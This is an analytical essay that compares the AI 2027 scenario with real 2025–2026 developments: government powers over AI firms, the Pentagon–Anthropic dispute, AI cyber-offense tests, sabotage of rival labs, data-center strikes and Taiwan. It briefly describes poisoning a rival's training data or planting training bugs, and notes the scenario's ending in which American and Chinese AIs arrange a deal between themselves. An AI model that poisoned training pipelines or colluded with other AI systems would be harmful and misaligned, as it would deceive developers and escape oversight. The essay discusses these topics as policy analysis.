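The priority power could provide part of this. A defense contractor can pass the priority of a government order on to its suppliers, so OpenBrain could claim rented chips ahead of other customers. A company that used all its chips itself could object that it does not sell computing, but that objection is weaker now that AI developers rent computing to one another, as xAI does to Anthropic.

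The allocation power is closer to what the story needs, since the Act mentions "facilities". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also treats the Act as a possible legal basis for bringing AGI development into one government project. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity would be easy to show for advanced chips, but it would be harder to show that national defense requires one company to have most of them when several contractors could each do part of the work.

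The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition property such as data centers. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A permanent transfer of data centers would therefore probably need a new law or the owners' agreement.

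Taking the compute would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so 30 percent would be 30 million. Building them would cost around $500 billion at his forecast price of about $17,000 each for that year. Older chips would be worth less, and OpenBrain could pay part of the bill, but the Pentagon's whole request for Defense Production Act funding for 2027 was $30.4 billion.

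Lawsuits would also take time. Bullock expected a company to obey a disputed order under protest, since refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. At OpenBrain's 50-fold research speed-up in September 2027, a two-week suspension of the order would make it lose almost two years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, if the speed-up depended on the added chips.

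*AI 2027* says in a footnote that the transfer would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests buying their cooperation. This is more believable than a transfer over their objections. The government could offer them money and a role in the joint project, and could use the Act's provision for voluntary agreements to let the companies coordinate. The threat of an allocation order would make the offer harder to refuse.

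Congress could narrow these powers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the president declares national emergencies, so the bill would do little to stop a president who believed AGI was near from using the power. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Trump invoked it for oil production on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so his administration considered at least some of its powers still in force.

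### Fewer rules and more contracts in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. His AI Action Plan, released that July, aimed to remove regulations and speed up data center construction, but it also recommended agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. This would be a milder form of the compute transfer in *AI 2027*, made with the companies' consent.

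The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Model testing also had support in both parties. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted before a January hearing that many recommendations of a bipartisan House task force, including better AI evaluations, matched the Action Plan.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI 2027* expected direct defense contracts with the leading company to grow significantly in late 2026. The actual contracts came more than a year earlier and went to four companies instead of one.

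Congress began to prepare for AGI in the defense law it passed in December. The law set up a committee of senior defense officials to forecast AI progress, study what rivals are doing and plan for systems such as AGI, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon also had until June 2026 to create a team to assess AI models, and another year to finish its standards for testing and security, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to be debating an AGI project by 2026 or 2027. The committee is a sign of the interest he predicted, but it has no authority over AI companies.

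In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Intel does not develop leading AI models, but the deal showed that a Republican administration was willing to own shares in a company it considered strategically important.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict between the government and an AI company was over how the military could use the company's model. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts within 180 days.

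On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such terms within three days. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company refused. Officials also warned that they could declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Lawfare reported that the administration chose the supply chain label and a government-wide ban a day later, apparently dropping the Defense Production Act threat.

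The Center for American Progress pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon should not have wanted to force Anthropic to supply a model that was dangerous to the military, or to remove one that was essential. It took the threats to be a negotiating tactic. Baker had explained that such a tactic can work because a power that might apply can make a company cooperate before the government has to use it.

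The threats also conflicted with the administration's promise to deregulate AI. The law firm Jones Walker said the attempt to make a company redesign its safety measures was probably the most far-reaching act of AI regulation in American history. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress did not pass the Act to let officials "extort American companies".

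The Pentagon had a practical concern, because a military that builds its systems around one model needs to know that the supplier will not object in the middle of an operation. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised questions about this kind of reliability, but argued that the supply chain label went beyond what the law allowed. The Pentagon could have dealt with the problem by buying from another company.

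Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the government had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, with conflicting results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | Blocks the government-wide ban for the time being |
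| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Leaves the Pentagon's label in place during the case |
| 28 August | Federal judge | Blocks the Pentagon's designation under one law |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upholds Claude's exclusion under the other law, by 2 votes to 1 |

MeriTalk reported that after the April decision, other agencies could still use Claude, and defense contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work. The appeals court later found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options afterward. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA objected that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less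 sure of what the government could punish.

The Pentagon therefore won the right to reject Anthropic's product, which is much less than the power to direct the company. The blacklist cost Anthropic business but did not make it change Claude, and it left the Pentagon without the models of one of the country's two or three leading developers. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the government draws the leading company closer at each step.

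OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, within hours of the action against Anthropic. The agreement allowed the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It would run the models on cloud servers and involve engineers with security clearances. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, according to reports that Rozenshtein cites.

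Because several suppliers were available, the Pentagon did not need to force Anthropic to work for it, and the competition made it harder for any one company to insist on its terms. If a single company like OpenBrain were years of research ahead of everyone else, the government could not switch to a comparable supplier, so it would have a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

### Rules on releasing powerful models

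American developers decide for themselves when to release a model. CAISI tests models with the companies' cooperation, but it has no general power to forbid a release.

Congress was slow to change the government's powers over AI companies. In June 2026, a proposed federal AI law covering subjects such as cybersecurity and research security was still a discussion draft, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Two Democratic senators also planned a bill on how the Pentagon buys, tests and uses AI, which would regulate the military more than the AI companies.

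On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House sees advanced AI partly as a security problem, as *AI 2027* predicted. But a task force can coordinate agencies without authority over companies, and there is no public evidence that this one has taken charge of AI development.

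### The NSA's request

In December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story, which relied on people familiar with the request.

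*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the matter to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they might with enough compute. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and complete it.

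In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. It remains unclear whether every company did what the government had asked.

The talks may have gone beyond cryptography. VandeHei's article, reproduced in a forum post by interstice (2026), reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is right, the government had some influence over releases in 2026 that no public law describes. The report does not show whether the NSA could have forced an unwilling company to comply.

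A private request lets officials act in days without drawing attention to a weakness, and it lets a company cooperate without accepting a permanent rule. But Congress and the courts cannot easily check an arrangement they don't know about, and a company cannot tell whether its rivals are receiving the same treatment.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was asking for Anthropic's help with a security problem while the department was excluding Anthropic's product as a security risk.

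### How the real steps compare

| Degree | Scenario's date | Publicly known by early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | February 2027 | Companies tell the NSA and CAISI about cryptographic advances from summer 2026 | Danger to encryption |
| Contracts | Growth in late 2026 | Four companies get contracts in July 2025; the Pentagon blacklists one of them in 2026 | Military use, then a dispute over its terms |
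| Security requirements | February to August 2027 | Some OpenAI staff need clearances for classified work; no known rule for all leading developers | Access to classified systems |
| Access before release | No stated right | Voluntary testing, and reported NSA objections to some models | Hacking and other security risks |
| A say in management | October 2027 | The NSA asks two companies to limit one line of research | Danger to encryption, and fear of theft |
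| Forced transfer | November 2027, in one ending | Nothing | None |
| Ownership | Considered and rejected in February 2027 | No stake in a leading AI developer | None |

*AI 2027* was right that the government would begin with informal contacts and contracts, and both came early. The NSA's request is the closest match to the scenario's later steps, because officials tried to influence which research a company did and who could do it. But the request covered only one subject, and the companies' managers still made the decisions. The government has not tried to move chips between companies. The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted is not yet due, and neither the defense committee nor the Super Intelligence Force comes close to it.

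The government's reasons for acting only partly matched those in the scenarios. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over military use of Anthropic's models and who sets the limits. Politics also mattered, since Hegseth wanted to establish that a supplier could not overrule the department. The NSA worried about what AI could do to encryption, whoever used it. Theft by China was part of that worry, and competition with China influenced the Action Plan, but no theft of an American model had forced officials to act.

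Later steps toward government control are hard to predict from earlier ones. The government can end a dispute over contract terms by switching suppliers, whereas a stolen model would give officials a reason to impose security rules on every leading company at once. The NSA's approach depends on companies telling it about dangerous results before anyone else finds them. A company that has seen the Pentagon blacklist a competitor may tell the government less.

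## Sabotage, strikes on data centers and Taiwan

A government that fears losing a race to AGI can strengthen its own project or damage its rival's. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China hack each other's research. The Pentagon also plans strikes on Chinese data centers, and hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, but neither happens in the story.

### Covert sabotage

An intruder can sabotage AI research without destroying anything, by slipping bad examples into the training data or a small fault into the training software. Many experiments fail anyway, so the researchers may give up on a good idea without learning why it failed.

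Dean expects minor attempts to poison data in 2026 and much more aggressive attacks after China steals Agent-2's weights. At first both sides try to stay hidden, because a lasting bug can delay the rival for weeks or months. Later they worry less about getting caught, since relations are already bad.

Dean measures the damage from sabotage by how much it reduces the rival's research speed-up. If DeepCent would have worked at 10 times the ordinary pace and American hackers hold it to 9 times, they have slowed it by 10 percent.

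| Date | US slows China by | China slows the US by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

Dean's worked example doesn't match this table. A footnote gives the American speed-up in August 2027 as 25, compared with 27.78 without Chinese sabotage. That is a loss of 10 percent, which is the table's figure for the damage to China. With the table's figure of 3 percent for the damage to the US, the speed-up without sabotage would have been about 25.8.

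In December 2027, algorithmic progress is 1,000 times the ordinary pace at OpenBrain, the American project, and 200 times at DeepCent, the Chinese one. Without sabotage, these speed-ups would be about 1,050 and 330, so hacking increases OpenBrain's advantage in pace from about threefold to fivefold. Even after losing 40 percent of its speed-up, DeepCent makes more than six months of ordinary algorithmic progress every day.

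China does less damage in this forecast because its AIs are much worse at hacking. Its isolated development zone also protects it better. Dean tentatively expects defense to gain an advantage over attack on both sides during 2028. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, is less optimistic about defense and argues that unreliable AI favors attackers who tolerate collateral damage, because a malfunction harms them less than it harms a defender.

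Isolated systems can still be sabotaged. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, although their control systems had no internet connection. But an attack like this can reveal the flaws it uses, which the victim can then fix. The attacker can also lose a source of intelligence, so an agency that can read its rival's research may prefer to keep spying rather than sabotage it.

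### The hacking advantage that sabotage needs

Dean based the 40 percent partly on his January 2025 online poll of ten people. The poll used a measure called the hacking horizon. An AI with a ten-hour horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals ten hours.

The participants considered a cyberwar in which China's best AI has a hacking horizon of one day. They estimated that the American AI would need a horizon of 23.2 days for sabotage to add at least a month to the US lead within three months, which would slow China by about a third. Dean concludes that American AI would need a hacking horizon 10 to 50 times as long as that of Chinese AI.

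| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.7 times |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 times |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times |

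OpenBrain reaches the required advantage only at the end of 2027, when its AI has a horizon of about 100 years of full-time work and DeepCent's has a horizon of about 2 years. Both are far longer than the horizons in the poll. A 50-fold advantage may not have the same effect at these lengths, because an AI with a two-year horizon might find most of the flaws in its own network before an attacker could use them.

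The forecast for 2025 and 2026 has held up well. It projects that the leading American model's horizon will double about every 4.9 months between December 2024 and December 2026. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months it had estimated in November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then improved even faster. UK AISI measures horizons at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent and doesn't use Dean's five-person teams, so growth rates are easier to compare than horizons.

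The forecast for 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's horizon grows 40,000-fold in a year, doubling every 24 days. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach about 29 hours in December 2027. The 40 percent slowdown therefore depends on the scenario's research speed-up.

China's present lag in hacking is far too short to give the United States a 23-fold advantage. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in mid-2026 The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. Another UK AISI estimate put it at four to seven months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of that length gives American models a 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold advantage, while a 23-fold advantage would require a lead of about 21 months. UK AISI also says the lag gives defenders time to prepare with the strongest models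 before others have similar ones, which helps explain why Dean expects China to do so little damage.

### AI hackers in 2025 and 2026

States have already used AI agents for hacking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations around the world. The group was spying rather than sabotaging AI research. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

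The models have improved a lot since then. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

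| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. Until April 2026, no model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The new test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, though a government with its own copy of a model could switch them off too.

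Results on real systems were less one-sided. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". A state-protected AI project would probably be at least as difficult a target as those in the elite category.

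A saboteur could also attack the industrial equipment that powers and cools a data center. In spring 2026, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office network. A newer version of the model completed the attack soon afterward.

All this suggests that AI hacking is at least as advanced as Dean expected for the end of 2026. It doesn't show that the United States could seriously slow a Chinese project, because American and Chinese defenders can use similar models to find flaws in their own systems.

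### Attacks on data centers

The Pentagon's plan for strikes on Chinese data centers is a last resort in *AI 2027*. It comes up in October 2027, when OpenBrain's managers and officials discuss whether to stop using Agent-4. They could slow down without losing their lead only if the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. *AI 2027* calls both options "extreme and unlikely", and no strike takes place.

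The country that is behind has the strongest reason to strike. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, which its owner has a reason to use before anyone else catches up. If China expected to reach superintelligence three months after America, it might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as attacking American data centers. Alexander also sees some hope, since the same fear could persuade both countries to make a deal.

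The case for a strike depends on how much it would reduce the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose a country believes its rival has a 30 percent chance, and that a strike would reduce this to 20 percent. The strike is worthwhile only if a tenth of the harm from being dominated is greater than the expected harm from the war it could start. A leader who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, or who expects the rival to rebuild quickly, has little reason to attack.

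In the scenario, China would be more exposed to bombing than the United States because most of its AI compute is in the development zone at Tianwan by late 2027. This concentration protects the project from hackers but lets an attacker destroy most of it by striking one site. The largest real American data center, Colossus 2, has only about 2 percent of the world's AI compute.

Other dangers would restrain both sides. The Tianwan zone is next to a nuclear power plant, so American bombs could release radioactive material. China would need long-range missiles to hit data centers deep inside the United States, and American commanders might mistake the missiles for a nuclear attack. Saboteurs who cut power lines would be less likely to start a nuclear war but would do less lasting damage.

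Early on 1 March 2026, after a major US and Israeli assault on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

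The damage disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. It affected banking, payments and food delivery, among other businesses, and some disruption continued until at least 11 March. Iran later threatened data centers elsewhere in the region, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military, which ran an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

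Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). That article calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. The strikes show that a country already at war may treat a data center as a legitimate target, and that inexpensive drones can put one out of service. They are weaker evidence for the strikes considered in *AI 2027*, because Iran was not trying to slow AI research and attacked sites in small neighboring countries without nuclear weapons.

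### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of sabotage could prevent a race from reaching its most dangerous stage. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by the director of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive and the then head of Scale AI. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert hacking and then, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Each country would know this in advance, so none would make the attempt.

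*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. It argues that countries will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone likes the theory, and that the right measures can turn that temptation into stable deterrence. The original paper suggests making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and building data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

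MAIM works only if countries can see when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. Satellites can find a gigawatt data center but can't show whether the AI inside speeds up research by a factor of 3 or 25. In *AI 2027*, China learns about Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from a spy, whom the Americans catch in August 2027, just before the most dangerous developments. Strong security therefore weakens deterrence, because measures that stop a rival from stealing a model also stop it from seeing how good the model is. Inspections could help, but only if both countries agreed to them.

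MAIM also depends on sabotage being effective. By Dean's numbers, hacking alone would not stop either project, and China could slow the American one by only 5 percent. Deterrence would hardly be mutual unless China was also prepared to bomb data centers. Even then, the researchers and copies of the model could survive, and the work could continue at other sites. A defender of MAIM can answer that an attack only needs to delay the rival long enough for the attacker to catch up or negotiate, but at a 25-fold research speed-up, the leader would quickly make up a month's delay once it resumed work.

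Both sides have to believe the threats. A leader considering an attack on another nuclear power has to think that coming second in the race to AGI would be worse than risking nuclear war. China's leaders have shown little sign of believing this, so American leaders might doubt their threat. The theory is more persuasive for a later period, when both governments have seen AI speed up research and agree that the winner could dominate the loser.

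The hardest condition to meet is that fighting stays limited. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because a country that strikes first still expects a devastating response from the other side's surviving weapons. In an AI race, an early attack might succeed and leave the victim unable to respond in the same way, while a secret project could win everything. Both countries then have reasons to cheat and to strike early, and either could misread the other's actions.

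Despite this objection, MAIM could still deter some countries. A country with nuclear weapons can retaliate for an attack on its data centers by other means, which gives rivals a reason for caution but also makes their threat to attack less believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers facing a loss of this kind have sometimes started preventive wars. *Tipping the Scales* also expects AI in cyber operations to weaken people's ability to de-escalate a crisis.

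MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of the temptation to attack than as a plan for keeping the peace. It would work better with inspections and agreed limits, but countries that had those would depend less on threats of sabotage.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

In *AI 2027*, members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026, as a way to remove the West's advantage in chips. Hawks raise the idea again in August 2027, when TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. Real American companies depend on TSMC just as heavily, because it makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google.

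An invasion of Taiwan in August 2027 would come too late to change much in the scenario. It would stop new chips from arriving but would not remove those already in American data centers. Dean's compute forecast implies a world stock of about 74 million H100-equivalents at the end of August, rising to 100 million in December. If American companies lost 80 percent of their new chips after August, they would have about 21 percent less compute in December than otherwise.

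The effect on research would probably be smaller. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind...*, a forum post with a simple model of the race, assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so 21 percent less compute would slow research by 11 percent. The post also assumes that the US government would respond by merging American AI projects. This would give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute, more than making up for a few months without new chips. In its model, America keeps its lead after an invasion unless China has also stolen Agent-2.

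A longer interruption would matter more, but it is very unlikely to bring China level with the United States in compute within a few years. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could roughly catch up by cutting off the American chip supply from Taiwan, which would leave the American leader with no lead to give up if it needed to slow down for safety. At the end of 2026, the United States should have about 40 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies about 2 million of their own. If Americans still received a fifth of the new chips they expected in 2027, they would add 9 million, while Huawei would probably add less than 1 million. The American advantage would fall only from about 20 times to 17, whereas without an invasion it could grow to 30 times.

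China would lose chips as well, because the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad come from Taiwan. Even if TSMC's factories survived the fighting, China could not simply take them over, because they need foreign machines, materials, software and engineers. A war could also lead South Korea to cut off the memory that Chinese chipmakers need. The other harms to China would include sanctions, lost trade and the risk of nuclear war with the United States.

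A blockade would be less destructive and easier to reverse. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so a blockade that kept out fuel could eventually force the chip factories to close, even if it didn't stop the chips themselves, which usually leave by air. China would also have a chance to back down before the two sides started shooting.

### The likelihood of a war over Taiwan

China is clearly preparing for a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes barges for landing troops on beaches and exercises with civilian ferries that can carry military vehicles. China's frequent exercises around the island could also let it move quickly to a blockade. Its forces held the Strait Thunder exercise in April 2025 and practiced blocking Taiwan's ports in the Justice Mission exercise that December.

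The year 2027 often comes up in these discussions because it is the centennial of the Chinese military. In 2023, CIA director William Burns said Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by then, but that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

Specialists have been much more confident that China could blockade Taiwan than that it could conquer the island. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for a January 2024 report. Most thought China could carry out a blockade, but only about a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought it could invade successfully. The survey measured opinions about China's ability, not the probability of an attack, and that ability has grown since. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise with members of Congress that began with China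 sealing off Taiwan in the summer of 2027 rather than landing troops.

The United States has sent mixed signals about Taiwan since 2025. In August 2025 Trump said Xi had promised not to invade while Trump was president. The administration approved about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan that December. It has also pressed Taiwanese companies to make more chips in the United States, and in a January 2026 trade deal they promised to invest $250 billion there.

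TSMC's factories in Arizona will slowly reduce dependence on Taiwan. They began making advanced chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. But the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and expects to start production in early 2028.

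If chip production in Arizona reduced American dependence on Taiwan from 80 to 60 percent by August 2027, an invasion would leave American companies with 16 percent less compute in December instead of 21 percent. Production in Arizona would make a greater difference in a war lasting years. It would also weaken China's reason to attack Taiwan over chips, though it could make the United States less willing to defend the island.

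### The missing war in *AI 2027*

Critics object that *AI 2027* describes military movements around Taiwan but no war there. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues more broadly that AI forecasts tend to leave out the possibility of such a war. A war could disrupt chip supplies, electricity and investment just when the forecasts expect them to grow fastest.

The omission is reasonable for a story that follows a single path to AGI in 2027. If the chance of a war were 3 percent a year, for example, the most likely story about one year would not include one. The omission matters more in forecasts that put AGI later. At the same rate, the chance of a war would be about 11 percent over four years and 24 percent over nine, which is high enough to affect estimates of when AGI will arrive.

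The scenario also gives China's leaders an unusual reason to fight, because both they and the US government think superintelligence is months away and will decide who rules. Estimates of the risk of war based on ordinary politics would therefore be too low. But an invasion of Taiwan at that point would do little to the chip supply that matters. To hurt American AI badly, China would have to invade a year or two before AGI, when its leaders would be less certain that AGI was coming.

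## Countries missing from the two-player story

Taiwan appears in *AI 2027* mainly as a place the United States and China might fight over. Its government makes no decisions in the story, and no government besides the American and Chinese ones has much more influence.

### Other countries in *AI 2027*

In May 2027 the British government, which should be the best-informed ally, knows nothing about OpenBrain's best models. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, and it uses its best models internally. In August the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, because it may need their goodwill in a conflict.

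In AI 2027, U.S. allies realize in October that Washington has been placating them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the race continues. Russia tries and fails to steal Agent-2. It routinely steals algorithmic secrets but has no major AGI project that could use them. In the scenario's race ending, the other countries watch the arms buildup "in horror" until the American and Chinese AIs arrange a deal.

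Dean's compute forecast also gives other countries a small role. The share of the world's AI chips owned outside the United States and China falls from 9 percent at the end of 2024 to 5 percent at the end of 2027, because the largest American companies buy more aggressively. The stock owned outside the two countries still grows from under 0.8 million to 5 million H100-equivalents. But the story gives American companies 70 percent of the world's compute in August 2027 and China 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent, twice China's share, plays no part in the plot.

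### Control of a needed input

A country without a leading AI developer can influence the race by controlling something the developers need, by hosting much of their compute, or through its laws and market.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control inputs needed for advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Dean estimates that TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of its market and that SK Hynix in South Korea has about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory.

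If the Netherlands refused to sell new chipmaking machines, AI research would take a long time to slow, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. A halt in Korean memory exports would affect research sooner. Under the same assumptions as for an invasion of Taiwan, if American companies lost 60 percent of their new chips after August 2027, their research would be about 8 percent slower in December. Stockpiled memory would reduce the slowdown, while a halt by Samsung, the other Korean supplier, would increase it.

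The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. This is a good reason to expect cooperation against China, but it doesn't mean the allies would accept every American decision about AGI. The United States also depends on them, and could not quickly replace the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The Dutch and Koreans could use American dependence on their companies to bargain for chips or access to models, which would be less risky than an embargo against a country that helps defend them.

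### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states want to gain influence by hosting AI infrastructure. When President Trump visited in May 2025, American technology companies announced deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The largest project was a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents it as part of a new partnership between the two governments. G42, a state-run Emirati company, leads the consortium behind the campus.

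OpenAI's part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Dean expected an H100-equivalent to need about 700 watts in 2026, so a gigawatt could power about 1.4 million of them, more than all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025.

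Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, has announced plans to buy 600,000 chips over three years. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* reports that Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8–10 gigawatts.

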